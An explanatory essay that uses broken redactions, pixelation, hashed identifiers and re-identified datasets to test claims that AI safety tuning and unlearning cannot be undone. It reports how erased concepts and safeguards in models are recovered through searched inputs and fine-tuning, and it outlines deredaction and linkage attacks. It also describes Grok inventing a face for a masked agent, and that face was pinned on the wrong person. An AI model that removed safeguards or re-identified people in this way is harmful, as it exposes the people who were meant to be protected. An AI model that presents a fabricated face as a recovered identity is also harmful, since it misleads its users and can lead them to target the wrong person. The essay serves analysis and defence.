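# What broken redaction and anonymization teach about claims that AI safeguards cannot be undone

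## What it means to say that something cannot be undone

A one-way transformation is a change to data or to an AI model that someone claims is impossible, or at least impractical, to reverse. Government offices black out names in a file before they publish it. Hospitals strip identifying details from patient records before sharing them with researchers. AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, or try to remove dangerous knowledge from the models. In each case the result goes to strangers, some of whom want to recover the original. Its safety depends on the claim that they cannot.

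When an AI developer calls a safeguard permanent, older kinds of one-way transformation help us judge how far to believe the claim, because people have attacked those transformations for decades and published what they found.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced a way to remove a visual concept, such as an artist's style, from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator. According to the abstract, the method removes concepts "permanently" and "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". The project page uses a weaker phrase, "not easy to circumvent". Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), whose team included the 2023 paper's lead author, retested the method and several others in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. With one version of the method, the erased concept appeared in 3.6% of images made with ordinary prompts and 65.9% of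 images made with inputs the testers had searched for to bring it back. This result contradicts the abstract's claim that the method cannot be circumvented. Whether it also contradicts the project page depends on what "easy" means.

### The transformations

Redaction removes or covers passages in a document before release. Pixelation divides part of an image into blocks and fills each with its average colour, so a face or a line of text becomes coarse squares. Anonymization changes records about people so that nobody can tell whom a record describes, usually by dropping names, making details such as birth dates less precise, or publishing only totals.

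A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which training sets. The training program gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this across trillions of words. Developers call this long first stage pretraining. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In safety fine-tuning, those examples teach the model to refuse harmful requests. Unlearning, which is usually also done by further training, aims to remove particular knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

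*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can find the particular numbers in a model that hold a particular fact and delete them like a row in a database. A developer who wants a model free of a document's influence can train a new one from scratch without that document, but this is very expensive. Much of what is now called unlearning aims instead to keep certain content out of the model's answers.

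The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run a copy and fine-tune it further. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send text to those computers and get text back.

### Gone, too costly, or only covered

Someone who calls a transformation irreversible may mean that the information is gone, that it is present but too difficult to extract, or that something covers it. Each meaning gives a very different reason for confidence that the transformation cannot be undone.

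Information is gone when many originals give the same output and nothing else tells them apart. Roll two dice and announce only the total. If the total is 7, the first die could show anything from 1 to 6, each number as likely as it was before the announcement, and no amount of computing will narrow that down. Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, the 1949 paper that put cryptography on a mathematical footing, called this condition perfect secrecy. In symbols, with $T$ for the secret and $S$ for whatever the attacker already knows, every possible value $t$ must satisfy

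$$P(T = t \mid \text{output}, S) = P(T = t \mid S).$$

The equation compares the attacker's best guess after the release with the best guess before it. The condition can hold even if the attacker already knows a good deal about the secret, as long as the release adds nothing to that knowledge.

The condition is also fragile, because a total of 12 reveals both dice, and a total of 7 reveals the first die to anyone who saw the second. Similarly, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that a fact unlearned by a language model can often still be recovered by reasoning over related facts that the model retains. A model that can no longer name someone's uncle may still be able to name the person's father and the father's brother.

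Information is present but too hard to extract when the output determines the original, but finding the original takes more work than anyone can do. Shannon's own example shows how close this can be to the previous case. A simple substitution cipher swaps each letter of the alphabet for another according to a secret table, and there are 26!, or about $4 \times 10^{26}$, such tables. An interceptor with only 15 letters of the scrambled text will usually find many messages that fit, and couldn't choose among them even with unlimited time. With 50 letters, usually only one message fits. Shannon put the crossover at about 30 letters. Past that point, only the work of solving the cipher protects the message, and newspaper readers can do that work, since they solve ciphers of this kind as puzzles.

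Modern practice relies heavily on the effort needed to recover data, and the better standards are explicit about this. NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, the US standards agency's guide to wiping drives and other media, defines sanitization as making access to data "infeasible for a given level of effort". In the July 2025 draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) grade methods by the attacker they must withstand. "Clear" protects against simple recovery through a device's normal interface, while "purge" has to withstand a state-of-the-art laboratory. One purging technique, cryptographic erase, destroys only the key and leaves all the encrypted data on the drive. This is very strong when done properly, but the data can still be recovered if a backup of the key exists.

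Other information is merely covered. It is still in the release, and anyone can get it by a route the publisher did not consider. The standard case is a black rectangle drawn over text that is still in the file. Shannon mentioned invisible ink and messages hidden in innocent-looking letters, but left such concealment out of his theory as "primarily a psychological problem". Some unlearning also seems to cover information rather than remove it. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that cut the success rate of open-ended hazardous requests by 91.4% on one small model. The same model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell only from 49.32% to 48.01%. The paper concludes that the method mainly steers the model toward refusing and does not erase the underlying facts.

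These cases can look identical from the outside. A model that refuses to answer gives the same refusal whether the knowledge is absent, hard to recover, or available to anyone who rephrases the question. Even extensive ordinary use therefore provides little evidence about which case applies. To find out, someone has to try to recover the information.

### A four-digit PIN and a random key

The strength of a method does not settle whether its result can be undone, as hashing shows. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string that looks random. The same input always gives the same string, and for a well-designed function nobody knows a practical way to compute the input from the string. Companies have often hashed phone numbers or email addresses and called the result anonymous.

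Suppose a bank publishes the hash of a customer's four-digit PIN. An attacker cannot run the hash function backwards to recover the PIN, but can hash each of the 10,000 possible PINs until one matches the published hash. At a million hashes a second, trying them all takes a hundredth of a second and exploits no flaw in the hash function.

If the bank instead hashes a random 128-bit key, the equivalent of 128 coin flips, the function and the attack are the same, but there are $2^{128}$ candidates, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A machine that tried a trillion per second would need roughly $10^{19}$ years to try them all.

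Most real identifiers, like the PIN, have few enough possible values that a computer can try them all. Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), wrote in a 2012 FTC blog post that there are only a billion possible Social Security numbers, and that a laptop could hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. By 2024, FTC staff put the time at seconds. The mathematician John D. Cook gives the extreme case in *Hashing PII does not protect privacy* (2019), where the input is either "yes" or "no" and two tries are enough to find it.

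So whether something can be undone depends on the function, the set of candidates and the attacker. An attacker who knows that the customer used the day and month of a birthday has 366 candidates left. If the bank mixes a long random secret into the hash, an outsider cannot feasibly search for the input, but an employee who can read the secret needs at most 10,000 tries. Felten recommended such a secret after readers objected to an earlier suggestion about "salts", the random strings that systems commonly add before hashing and store beside the result. A salt prevents an attacker from preparing a table of answers in advance, but an attacker who can read it can still try all 10,000 candidates.

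Whether something can be undone also depends on who receives it. The FTC alleged that the counselling service BetterHelp sent its users' hashed email addresses to Facebook, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing. A company that already holds a list of addresses can hash its own list and look for matches.

The PIN can also show the difference between information that is hard to recover and information that is gone. Suppose the bank writes the hash as a decimal number and publishes only its last digit. About 1,000 PINs share each final digit, and no computer can tell from the digit which one is correct. Most of the information is gone, though the attacker's chance of a correct guess has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 1,000. If the bank later publishes the last digit of a second hash of the same PIN, computed with a different salt, about 100 PINs will fit both digits, so two releases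 that are fairly safe alone can be much less safe together.

### The full form of the claim

A claim of irreversibility that someone could actually check has this form:

> No attacker with access A, outside information S and budget B can recover target T better than the baseline within period P.

- **Access (A)** is what the attacker can touch: a printed page or the file behind it, a chat window or the weights.
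- **Outside information (S)** is whatever the attacker knows or can look up beyond the release, such as a phone directory or a second dataset.
- **Budget (B)** covers data, computing, money and skill, including skill the attacker can hire.
- **Target (T)** may be much less than the whole original. A journalist may need one name from a file. Someone attacking a safety-tuned model wants it to answer harmful questions, and has no use for the exact weights it had before.
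- **The baseline** is how well someone would do without the release, or with a model that never held the secret.
- **Period (P)** is how long the claim has to hold.

The baseline is the easiest of these to get wrong. The model that still scored 48.01% on four-option questions about cyberattacks should be compared with a model trained from scratch without the hazardous material, not with the 25% expected from blind guessing. A model that had never read the material would probably beat 25% too, from general knowledge of computing. Researchers call training from scratch the "gold standard" for unlearning, as Bogen and colleagues note, but it is often prohibitively expensive for today's largest models. They add that even a model trained this way can produce content resembling what its developers left out, because models generalize. A model that has "unlearned" something can therefore match the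 baseline exactly and still be of some use to an attacker.

European privacy regulators have been moving toward the long form of the claim. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014) held that anonymization should be "as permanent as erasure", but also told organizations to reassess the risks regularly, which would be unnecessary if anonymization were permanent. The Working Party's successor, the European Data Protection Board, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for consultation in July 2026. Under the draft, the likelihood of identifying someone must be insignificant in reality but need not be zero, and the same data can be anonymous for one holder and personal for another. The factors to weigh include restrictions on access, additional information that an attacker could obtain, the cost and time of obtaining it, and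 both current and reasonably foreseeable technology. The board counts a technique as available to a company that could easily hire someone to perform it. It also cautions against assuming that nobody will be motivated to try.

The word "irreversible" alone specifies none of these terms, and neither does "permanent". *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) does qualify the word, using the phrase "Quantization-Permanent Unlearning" in its title. Quantization stores a model's weights with less precision, here 4 bits each, to make the model cheaper to run, and the paper reports that existing unlearning methods fail under it. Unlearning that survives quantization is useful, but surviving quantization does not show that it would also survive retraining. The paper's evidence is also limited to multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and cyber hazards.

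### Releases that nobody can recall

How much this matters depends on whether the developer can still reverse a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. After the release, outside evaluation found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, every existing copy would still work. Similarly, the publisher of a court file or a spreadsheet of patient records can take down the page but can't remove the copies other people have saved.

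For a hosted model, the period P can be fairly short, because the safeguard only has to hold until the developer notices a problem and fixes it. For published weights or files, P lasts as long as the secret is worth having, and the safeguard has to withstand methods invented after release. The EDPB notes that the likelihood of re-identification typically rises over time, as techniques improve and more outside information becomes available. A method discovered in five years will work on every copy made today, and the publisher cannot patch those copies.

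Publication also changes whose budget counts. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers of open-weight models can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. But the work falls mainly on whoever does it first. If a skilled team takes a month to remove a safeguard and then posts the altered weights, everyone after them needs only the time and disk space for a download. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. An estimate of B based on the typical user will therefore be too low. It should be based on what the most capable person willing to share the result would spend.

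## Redacted and pixelated documents that were read again

Researchers and journalists have read the hidden parts of many redacted files, some with a few clicks and some after months of work. Sometimes the text was still in the file. In other cases the publisher had deleted it, but something left on the page still depended on the deleted text, so an attacker could test guesses against it.

### Text that never left the file

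A PDF is largely a list of drawing instructions, such as placing letters at a position or filling a rectangle with black. Drawing a black rectangle over a name adds an instruction but leaves the name in the file, so a reader can select the black area, copy it, and paste the name somewhere else.

In December 2025 the US Justice Department released thousands of files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and people soon reported reading text under the black boxes in this way. Washington Examiner reporters tried the method on certain documents and easily recovered some of the hidden text (*DOJ erroneously discloses information meant to be redacted from Epstein files*).

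The faulty documents were apparently not part of the main release, though. Wyatt (2025), in *A case study in PDF forensics*, examined a random sample of its 4,085 PDFs for the PDF Association, an industry body, and concluded that the department had redacted them correctly. The reports of faulty redaction that Wyatt checked concerned court exhibits the department had published earlier, including one from a lawsuit against JPMorgan Chase. In those exhibits, black boxes covered text that was still in the file. A later release of Epstein files had the same fault in places. Associated Press reporters could reveal some of the hidden text by double-clicking on it, according to The Standard's *Government says its fixing redactions in Epstein related files*. The same department therefore redacted some files well and others badly, and both kinds show black boxes on a screen.

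Bland, Iyer and Levchenko (2022), in *Story Beyond the Eye*, searched an archive of about 10 million US court documents for text left under redaction boxes. They found it in 710 documents, and it included 6,541 names and many entire paragraphs. Redaction software causes some of these failures. Of 11 tools the team found through web searches, two left all the text in place in normal use.

Cropping a PDF can fail in the same way, because the crop may only change which part of the page is displayed. In January 2018 the news site The Intercept published minutes from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, that were part of the archive Edward Snowden leaked. It had cropped one page. *Going Through Snowden Documents, Part 9* (October 2026) reported that common PDF tools restore the full page, including the names of agency staff and of a software tool that no earlier publication had mentioned.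 Anyone could have done this on the day of publication, but no one reported it for almost nine years. A long period without a known reversal is therefore weak evidence that a reversal is hard.

Some image filters also keep nearly all the information in the original picture. Photoshop's twirl filter moves a picture's pixels in a spiral, and twisting them the other way restores the picture. *On the (In)effectiveness of Mosaicing and Blurring as Tools for Document Redaction* (Hill, Zhou and colleagues, 2016) classes the filter as invertible and cites a 2007 case in which Interpol untwirled the face of a suspected child abuser.

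### Traces in the layout

Even when the publisher deletes the name, the width of the gap can help an attacker identify it. In most fonts the letters have different widths. In the version of Times New Roman that Microsoft Word uses, an "m" is almost three times as wide as an "i". Redaction tools usually keep the rest of the line where it was, so the gap is as wide as the missing word, and an attacker can discard every candidate that would not fit. Hill and colleagues trace this attack to 2004, when two researchers at a cryptography conference measured which of a few likely phrases best fitted a blacked-out space.

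Bland and colleagues found a finer trace in the positions of the letters that follow a deleted name. The letter widths Word uses differ slightly from those in the font file. When Word saves a PDF, it corrects for the difference by shifting letters sideways by distances too small to see. It adds up the error from left to right along the line, so the position of each visible letter can depend on the letters before it. If someone later deletes a name from the PDF, the letters after the gap often keep the shifts that the name caused.

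Bits are a convenient measure of how much this gives away. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the list of candidates. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely surnames takes

$$\log_2 1000 \approx 10 \text{ bits},$$

because ten halvings reduce 1,024 candidates to one. Bland and colleagues estimate that a typical PDF made in Word leaks about 13 bits about a deleted surname, which is roughly enough to single out one person among 8,000.

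None of the 11 tools removed every trace. The table gives the results for ordinary use.

| What an attacker could still get | Tools |
|---|---|
| All the text | PDFzorro, PDFescape Online |
| Exact width of the gap, and the nudges | PdfElement, Qoppa PDF Studio, Foxit PDF Pro, Nitro PDF |
| Width of the gap, without the original nudges | OpenText Brava, iText pdfSweep |
| Approximate width, measured from an image of the page | Adobe Acrobat, Rapid Redact, redactpdf.com |

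How much a tool leaked also depended on its settings. Acrobat leaked the exact width and the nudges if the user postponed saving. If the user locked the file, PDFzorro leaked only an approximate width.

Before this work, the Australian Cyber Security Centre had examined the 2017 version of Acrobat. It checked encryption, metadata, earlier revisions and several other places where text might survive, and concluded that Acrobat leaked no redacted information. Bland and colleagues point out that the centre had not considered the positions of the remaining letters. Its tests were fairly thorough, but they could only rule out leaks that the testers had thought of.

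To measure how often an attacker would guess right, the team simulated redactions in *New York Times* articles. The simulated attacker kept every name that matched the leftover traces and chose the most common one. For surnames in files from Word 2007 to 2016, this worked 59% of the time in Times New Roman and 81% in Calibri, long the default font in Microsoft Office. For a first name and surname together, it worked 38% of the time in Calibri. Without the document, an attacker could do little better than guess "Smith" every time, which would be right about 1% of the time.

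Results on real documents were much weaker. The team found 778 vulnerable redactions in collections of US government files and tried about 7 million forms of first names and surnames on 769 of them. Only three produced exactly one match. More than half produced none, which happens when the missing name is not in the dictionary. Among the redactions in Freedom of Information Act releases that did produce matches, a median of 494 names remained. The abstract's claim to "effectively deredact hundreds of real-world PDF redactions" is therefore easy to misread. In nearly every case the team shortened a list of possible names, and later in the paper they describe the method as a way of ruling out candidates.

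Part of the gap between 81% and three in 769 arises because the simulation counted a lucky guess among several matches as a success, and the missing name was always in the dictionary. In two further tests, the team took court files in which the text had survived, deleted the names properly and attacked the result. The right name was always among the matches, but it was only the 14th most common of 24 in one case and the 127th of 210 in the other, so choosing the most common name would have failed both times.

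However, an attacker rarely has to start from 7 million names. Cutting 7 million names to 494 shrinks the list by a factor of about 14,000. If the attacker knows that the missing name belongs to one of the 535 members of the US Congress, a reduction of that size will usually leave only the right one. As with the four-digit PIN, the protection depends on the number of possibilities, which here is the number of people the sentence could plausibly be about. The person doing the redacting may not know how short that list is for a well-informed reader.

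Working out how Word positions letters took the researchers several months, but their program could then reject about 80,000 guesses a second on an old laptop, enough to get through the whole dictionary in a minute and a half. They chose not to publish their models of Word.

### Comparing pixelated text with guesses

Pixelation replaces the values in each block of pixels with their average. A block 16 pixels wide and 16 high starts with 256 separate values and ends with one. No calculation can recover the 256 values from their average alone, so the claim that pixelation is irreversible is true for an arbitrary picture.

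Text is far from arbitrary, so identifying a pixelated name only requires choosing among likely candidates. A grey block can take 256 shades, so it can carry up to 8 bits. Two blocks can carry up to 16, more than the 10 bits needed to choose among 1,000 surnames, and a pixelated name often covers a dozen blocks or more. The real total is lower than the maximum because some shades hardly ever occur and neighbouring blocks tend to vary together, but it is still well over the 10 bits needed. The colour of a solid black box carries no bits, because it is the same whatever the box covers.

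The attacker therefore pixelates possible originals and looks for one that gives the same blocks, rather than trying to reverse the averaging. A hashed PIN can be recovered the same way, by hashing guesses. A sentence has too many possible originals to try one by one, but each block depends only on the few letters beneath it, so a program can test guesses for short, overlapping pieces of the line.

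Hill and colleagues improved on this with a statistical model borrowed from speech recognition. The model learned from thousands of example sentences what pixelated letters look like and which letters tend to follow which. They scored each result by counting the letters that had to be inserted, deleted or changed to correct it, then subtracting that count, as a percentage of the original's length, from 100%. Text was readable down to a score of about 70%. When the pixelation blocks were as large as the font size, average scores across four typefaces ranged from 91% to 96%.

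The program could recover sentences from coarser pixelation than it could random strings of digits or email addresses, because written English is predictable. If one block covers two letters, its average may be the same for "qu" and "uq", but only "qu" is likely in English. Substitution ciphers are solvable for the same reason. The program recovered readable sentences from 18-point type under 24-pixel blocks, where simple matching of candidates failed. It also recovered readable 24-point text from blurring, which spreads each pixel over its neighbours, up to a blur radius of 45 pixels. Simple matching stopped working at a radius of about 15 pixels, where people can nearly read the text unaided.

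To use the method, an attacker has to identify the font and its size and find exactly where the grid of blocks lies relative to the text. An error of a few pixels ruins the result. This was usually the slowest part of the researchers' own work, but they succeeded with every real screenshot they tried. They chose not to publish those examples because the people who posted them had meant to hide something. Pixelation does work if the blocks are large enough, because a block becomes as uninformative as a black bar as it approaches the size of the whole passage.

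### Recognising a face from a list

Faces vary more than letters do, and attacks on obscured faces try to recover only the person's identity. In *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016), McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov tested whether a neural network could learn to tell people apart in pictures that humans can't make out. They obscured photographs of 530 celebrities, trained the network on the obscured versions with the correct names attached, and tested it on other obscured photographs of the same people.

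| Test | Guessing | Clear photographs | Obscured photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 530 celebrities, 16-by-16-pixel blocks | 0.19% | 75% | 57% |
| 40 people, YouTube's face blur | 2.5% | 95% | 58% |

The network identified the right celebrity in only 75% of clear photographs, so heavy pixelation reduced its correct identifications by less than a quarter. On the set of 40 people, pixelation with the same block size did not reduce its accuracy at all. YouTube had recommended its face-blurring feature for protest footage, and the researchers were "at a complete loss" when they tried to identify the blurred faces by eye.

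The list of candidates matters even more here than with surnames. The attacker needs clear photographs of everyone who might be in the picture. The experiment made this easy, with over 100 training pictures per celebrity on average and test photographs from the same collections. A network trained this way can only name people on its list, so if it is shown a stranger, it will wrongly pick one of the 530. An employer with badge photographs of all its staff, or a social network with pictures of its users, can meet the need for photographs fairly easily. It is much harder for someone trying to identify a passer-by from one blurred frame with no idea who it might be.

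### Faces that software invented

People also make the opposite mistake of believing that software has recovered an original when it has made one up. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) describes a program that turns a tiny blurred face into a sharp portrait. In the hardest setting, it turns 16 by 16 pixels into 1,024 by 1,024, which is 4,096 pixels of output for each one of input. The program searches the faces that an image generator can produce for one that matches the blurred picture when shrunk.

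Many different faces shrink to the same blurred picture. Menon and colleagues show several that look like different people, and starting the search from a different random point gives a different face. So a match with the blurred picture doesn't show which face is the right one, even though it looks like strong confirmation. Picture quality doesn't show this either, because people rate the program's portraits almost as highly as real photographs. At a lower magnification, forty people gave the portraits an average of 3.60 out of 5, against 3.74 for real photographs.

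The missing detail comes from the pictures used to train the generator. The paper reports racial bias in its results and traces it mainly to the generator, which produced white faces much more often than others (73% of the time, according to an analysis the paper cites). A reconstructed portrait can therefore show features that are common in the training data but that the person photographed doesn't have.

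A blurred picture can be good evidence for choosing between known people even when it is useless for drawing an unknown one. McPherson and colleagues' network often named pixelated faces correctly, while PULSE could not find the right face from inputs that were about equally coarse. The pixelated celebrities kept 14 by 14 blocks. Choosing among 530 people takes about 9 bits, which a few hundred blocks can easily supply, but specifying a million pixels takes vastly more.

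In January 2026 this mistake harmed someone. After a masked agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, people on the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to "unmask" the agent in a still from a video. Within hours, an image of a bare face was circulating (NPR, 2026). The still showed only cloth over the lower half of the agent's face. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that such an image may look clear and yet be "devoid of reality" as a means of identification. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026), a PolitiFact fact-check, found that posts had attached the invented face to the name of a Missouri gun-shop owner who was not the agent. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *AI image of Alex Pretti’s killing is the latest altered photo* later described the result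 as misinformation "targeting the wrong person".

Partly accurate images are harder to judge. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in the same city, people shared an AI-sharpened still from a blurry video. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* compared it with the footage. Most of the general shapes matched, so someone who checked only those would have trusted the rest of the image, but the software had turned the bottom of a boot into something like a jagged rock and left a kneeling officer without visible hands.

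Unlike with these images, McPherson and colleagues knew the right answers and counted how often the network found them. Tests of AI models need the same check. If retraining an "unlearned" model makes it give detailed instructions again, someone still has to check that the instructions are correct, because a language model can write fluently about a procedure it never learned. Counting every confident answer as recovered knowledge would make unlearning look less effective than it is.

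### Redactions that hold

The best way to redact a name is to replace it in the source document with a fixed word such as "REDACTED" and then produce a new PDF or image. Bland and colleagues rate this the most secure option and note that the US National Security Agency already advises changing the source text first. Hill and colleagues recommend it too, because it also hides the length of the missing passage, which a black bar does not.

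Replacing the name works because the program that lays out the page never handles it. The program would produce exactly the same page for any other name, so the layout can't help anyone choose between candidate names, however much computing they have or whatever methods someone invents later. For the layout, this meets Shannon's condition for perfect secrecy. But the surrounding words can still identify the person. If the sentence goes on to call them the mayor of a particular town, replacing the name achieves very little.

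Sometimes the editor has no source document, or the law forbids changes outside the redacted passage. A new layout also makes it a little harder to show readers that the rest of the record is authentic, which is part of the reason for publishing it. The next best methods reduce the leak without ending it. Turning the page into an image before blacking out the name makes the measurements less exact. In a small experiment with ten names, Bland and colleagues estimated that this cut the information in the gap's width from about 11 bits to about 8 at ordinary scanning resolution. Eight bits would still narrow 1,000 equally likely surnames to about four, and they warn that the true leak may be larger. An editor can also black out the whole line, or round every gap up to a standard width and remove the small shifts in letter positions.

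Many black boxes still protect the text beneath them if that text has been deleted. Digits nearly always have equal widths, so the gap left by a deleted account number shows only how many digits it had. Long phrases have too many possible wordings to test. In a sample of 100 real redactions, Bland and colleagues counted 17 numbers and 26 phrases too long to attack, but 52 were personal names, which are the most exposed.

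Even a perfect redaction protects only the copy that contains it. In the later Epstein release, Associated Press reporters repeatedly found a name blacked out in one document and legible in another version of the same file, according to findings carried by The Standard. The German broadcaster DW found a recorded call to a tip line with the caller's phone number bleeped out, and a second version that gave the caller's full name and contact details. One publisher can also reveal what another has redacted. In January 2015 *Der Spiegel* published a Snowden document with one passage fully blacked out, and according to *Going Through Snowden Documents, Part 9*, its file has no technical fault. Six months later a journalist from another news organisation showed the same document at a conference with that passage uncovered, perhaps because she saw no reason to hide it. A video of the talk is still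 online.

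## Anonymized records that were traced back to people

A database without names can still identify people, just as a sentence with a name redacted can still describe the missing person. A hospital can delete every patient's name and still leave a birth date, a sex and a postcode in each row. Anyone who has a second list with those three details beside a name can match the two, which researchers call linkage. This works even if the hospital deleted the names properly, because the attacker gets them from the second list.

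### How ordinary details add up

About eight billion people are alive, so singling out one of them takes

$$\log_2 (8 \times 10^9) \approx 33 \text{ bits}.$$

A person's sex gives about 1 bit of information. A full birth date has about 29,000 possible values over an 80-year span, which gives nearly 15 bits. The United States has roughly 30,000 five-digit ZIP codes, which give up to 15 more. The total is close to 31 bits, and 28 are enough to single out one of the 248 million people who lived in the country in 1990.

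The bits add up in full only if the details are independent and every value is equally common. The average ZIP code in 1990 had about 8,300 residents, or 4,100 of each sex. If their birth dates were spread evenly over 29,000 days, a rough calculation shows that about 87% of them would be the only person of their sex in the ZIP code with their birth date. Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, reports the same figure from census data, finding that 87% of Americans had a combination of ZIP code, sex and birth date that was probably unique. But many people live in much larger ZIP codes, and for one with 35,000 residents the same calculation gives 55%. Later national estimates are lower too. Barth-Jones (2016), in *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy*, lists 63% from another researcher in 2006 and 28% from Sweeney's own work in 2013.

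Even a unique combination identifies nobody by itself. The attacker also needs a list that contains the person, with a name attached.

### The governor's hospital record

In the 1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, compiled a file on the medical care of about 135,000 employees and family members. It gave the file to researchers and sold a copy to industry. The file had no names, but it had nearly a hundred fields for each visit, including birth date, sex and ZIP code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter list for Cambridge, where the state's governor, William Weld, lived. Six people on the list had Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney could then pick out the governor's diagnoses and prescriptions in the insurance file.

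The case strongly influenced American health privacy rules, but the epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones thinks that people have misread it. In *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, Barth-Jones (2012) notes that the voter list held 54,805 of the city's roughly 99,000 residents, or 55%, so an unregistered man with Weld's date of birth could have lived in the same ZIP code. Based on the 150 to 175 men of Weld's age there, he calculates only a 62% to 66% chance that no one else shared Weld's birthday and the match was therefore correct.

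That estimate looks too low. It counts all the men of Weld's age, but the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. Barth-Jones himself estimated that about 35% of voting-age residents were missing from the list. That leaves about 61 of 174 men unchecked, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is about 85%.

The other part of the objection is stronger. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers had reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone could have found and confirmed his record from the news alone, without the voter list. An attacker who picked a Cambridge resident at random would not have known whether that person was in the file.

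Sweeney later tested whether people other than governors could be re-identified. According to Chief Healthcare Executive's *Latanya Sweeney Fights for Data Privacy One State at a Time*, her team paid $50 for a year of hospital discharge data from Washington State and re-identified 43% of 81 sample cases using newspaper stories about people who had gone to hospital. The patients did not need to be famous, but some information about their hospital stay had to have been published. The risk is lower for patients whose illness nobody wrote about, and neither this study nor the governor's case measures that risk.

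Sweeney's remedy was k-anonymity, in which the publisher makes details vaguer until every combination of the identifying fields appears in at least $k$ rows. An example in Sweeney's paper has $k = 2$, with birth dates cut to the year and ZIP codes to four digits. Two rows describe Black women born in 1965 in the area 0213*, so nobody can tell which row belongs to which woman. But both rows list hypertension, so a neighbour who knows that one of the women is in the table learns her diagnosis without knowing which row is hers.

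The method also assumes that the publisher can predict which fields an outsider might already know. That assumption is fairly realistic for a hospital table with a birth date column.

### When any detail can identify someone

In 2006 the internet company AOL released the search queries of 657,000 users for academic research. It had replaced each user's name with a number, but all of one person's searches carried the same number. User 4417749 had looked for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, homes sold in one subdivision, and several people called Arnold. *New York Times* reporters traced these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers, according to the report quoted in Battelle Media's *NYT Finds An AOL Searcher* (2006). The file had no column for names or addresses, but Arnold had typed identifying details into her searches. AOL had insisted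 that the data contained no personally identifiable information, and its chief technology officer resigned, according to CNN Money's *AOL, Part 2*.

Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published the film ratings of 500,000 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. Ratings of two obscure films can be enough to single out a subscriber's record, though most people would not think of a film rating as identifying. Choosing one record among 500,000 takes only 19 bits of information, and knowing that someone rated a film that one subscriber in a thousand has rated provides 10 of them.

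*Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) describes a program that takes whatever an attacker knows about someone's viewing, scores every record in the dataset by how well it fits, and gives no answer if no record passes a test for a match. The attacker needs two to eight ratings, some of which can be wrong, and the dates can be off by up to two weeks. The attack tolerates these errors because the data are sparse, meaning that the vast majority of subscribers have records unlike anyone else's in the dataset. Adding a little noise to the ratings would therefore not have helped much. Neither would k-anonymity, because an acquaintance could know about any of the films a subscriber rated.

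The researchers then matched public reviews on the Internet Movie Database with Netflix records and inferred the reviewers' apparent political preferences. Unlike in the AOL case, nobody confirmed these matches. The evidence for each match is how much better one Netflix record fit the reviews than the others did.

The anonymization of New York's taxi data failed in two ways. In 2014 the city released records of about 173 million trips after hashing the cabs' and drivers' licence numbers. The numbers follow a few short patterns, so there are only about 20 million possibilities. Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, hashed all of them within minutes and matched the results against the file to recover the real numbers. Random codes would have prevented this, but someone who saw a passenger get into a cab could still have found the trip, because the file also gave the time and place of each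 pick-up. Anthony Tockar, an intern at a data company, used dated photographs of celebrities entering cabs to find their trips and fares.

Times and places are especially good identifiers because few people share a routine. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the nearest antenna. Four records picked at random from a person's history were enough to single out 95% of the people.

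A larger dataset protects the people in it less than one might expect. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (2021) reports that three points singled out 98% of people in a dataset of 100,000 and 93% in a dataset of a million. The figure varies by place. For Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* (2015) found that four points singled out nearly 75%, and that further points raised this only to about 80%. These percentages count unique records. To name the person behind one, an attacker must know where that person was on several occasions, which is easy for a colleague or a spouse and harder for a stranger.

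### What the law accepts

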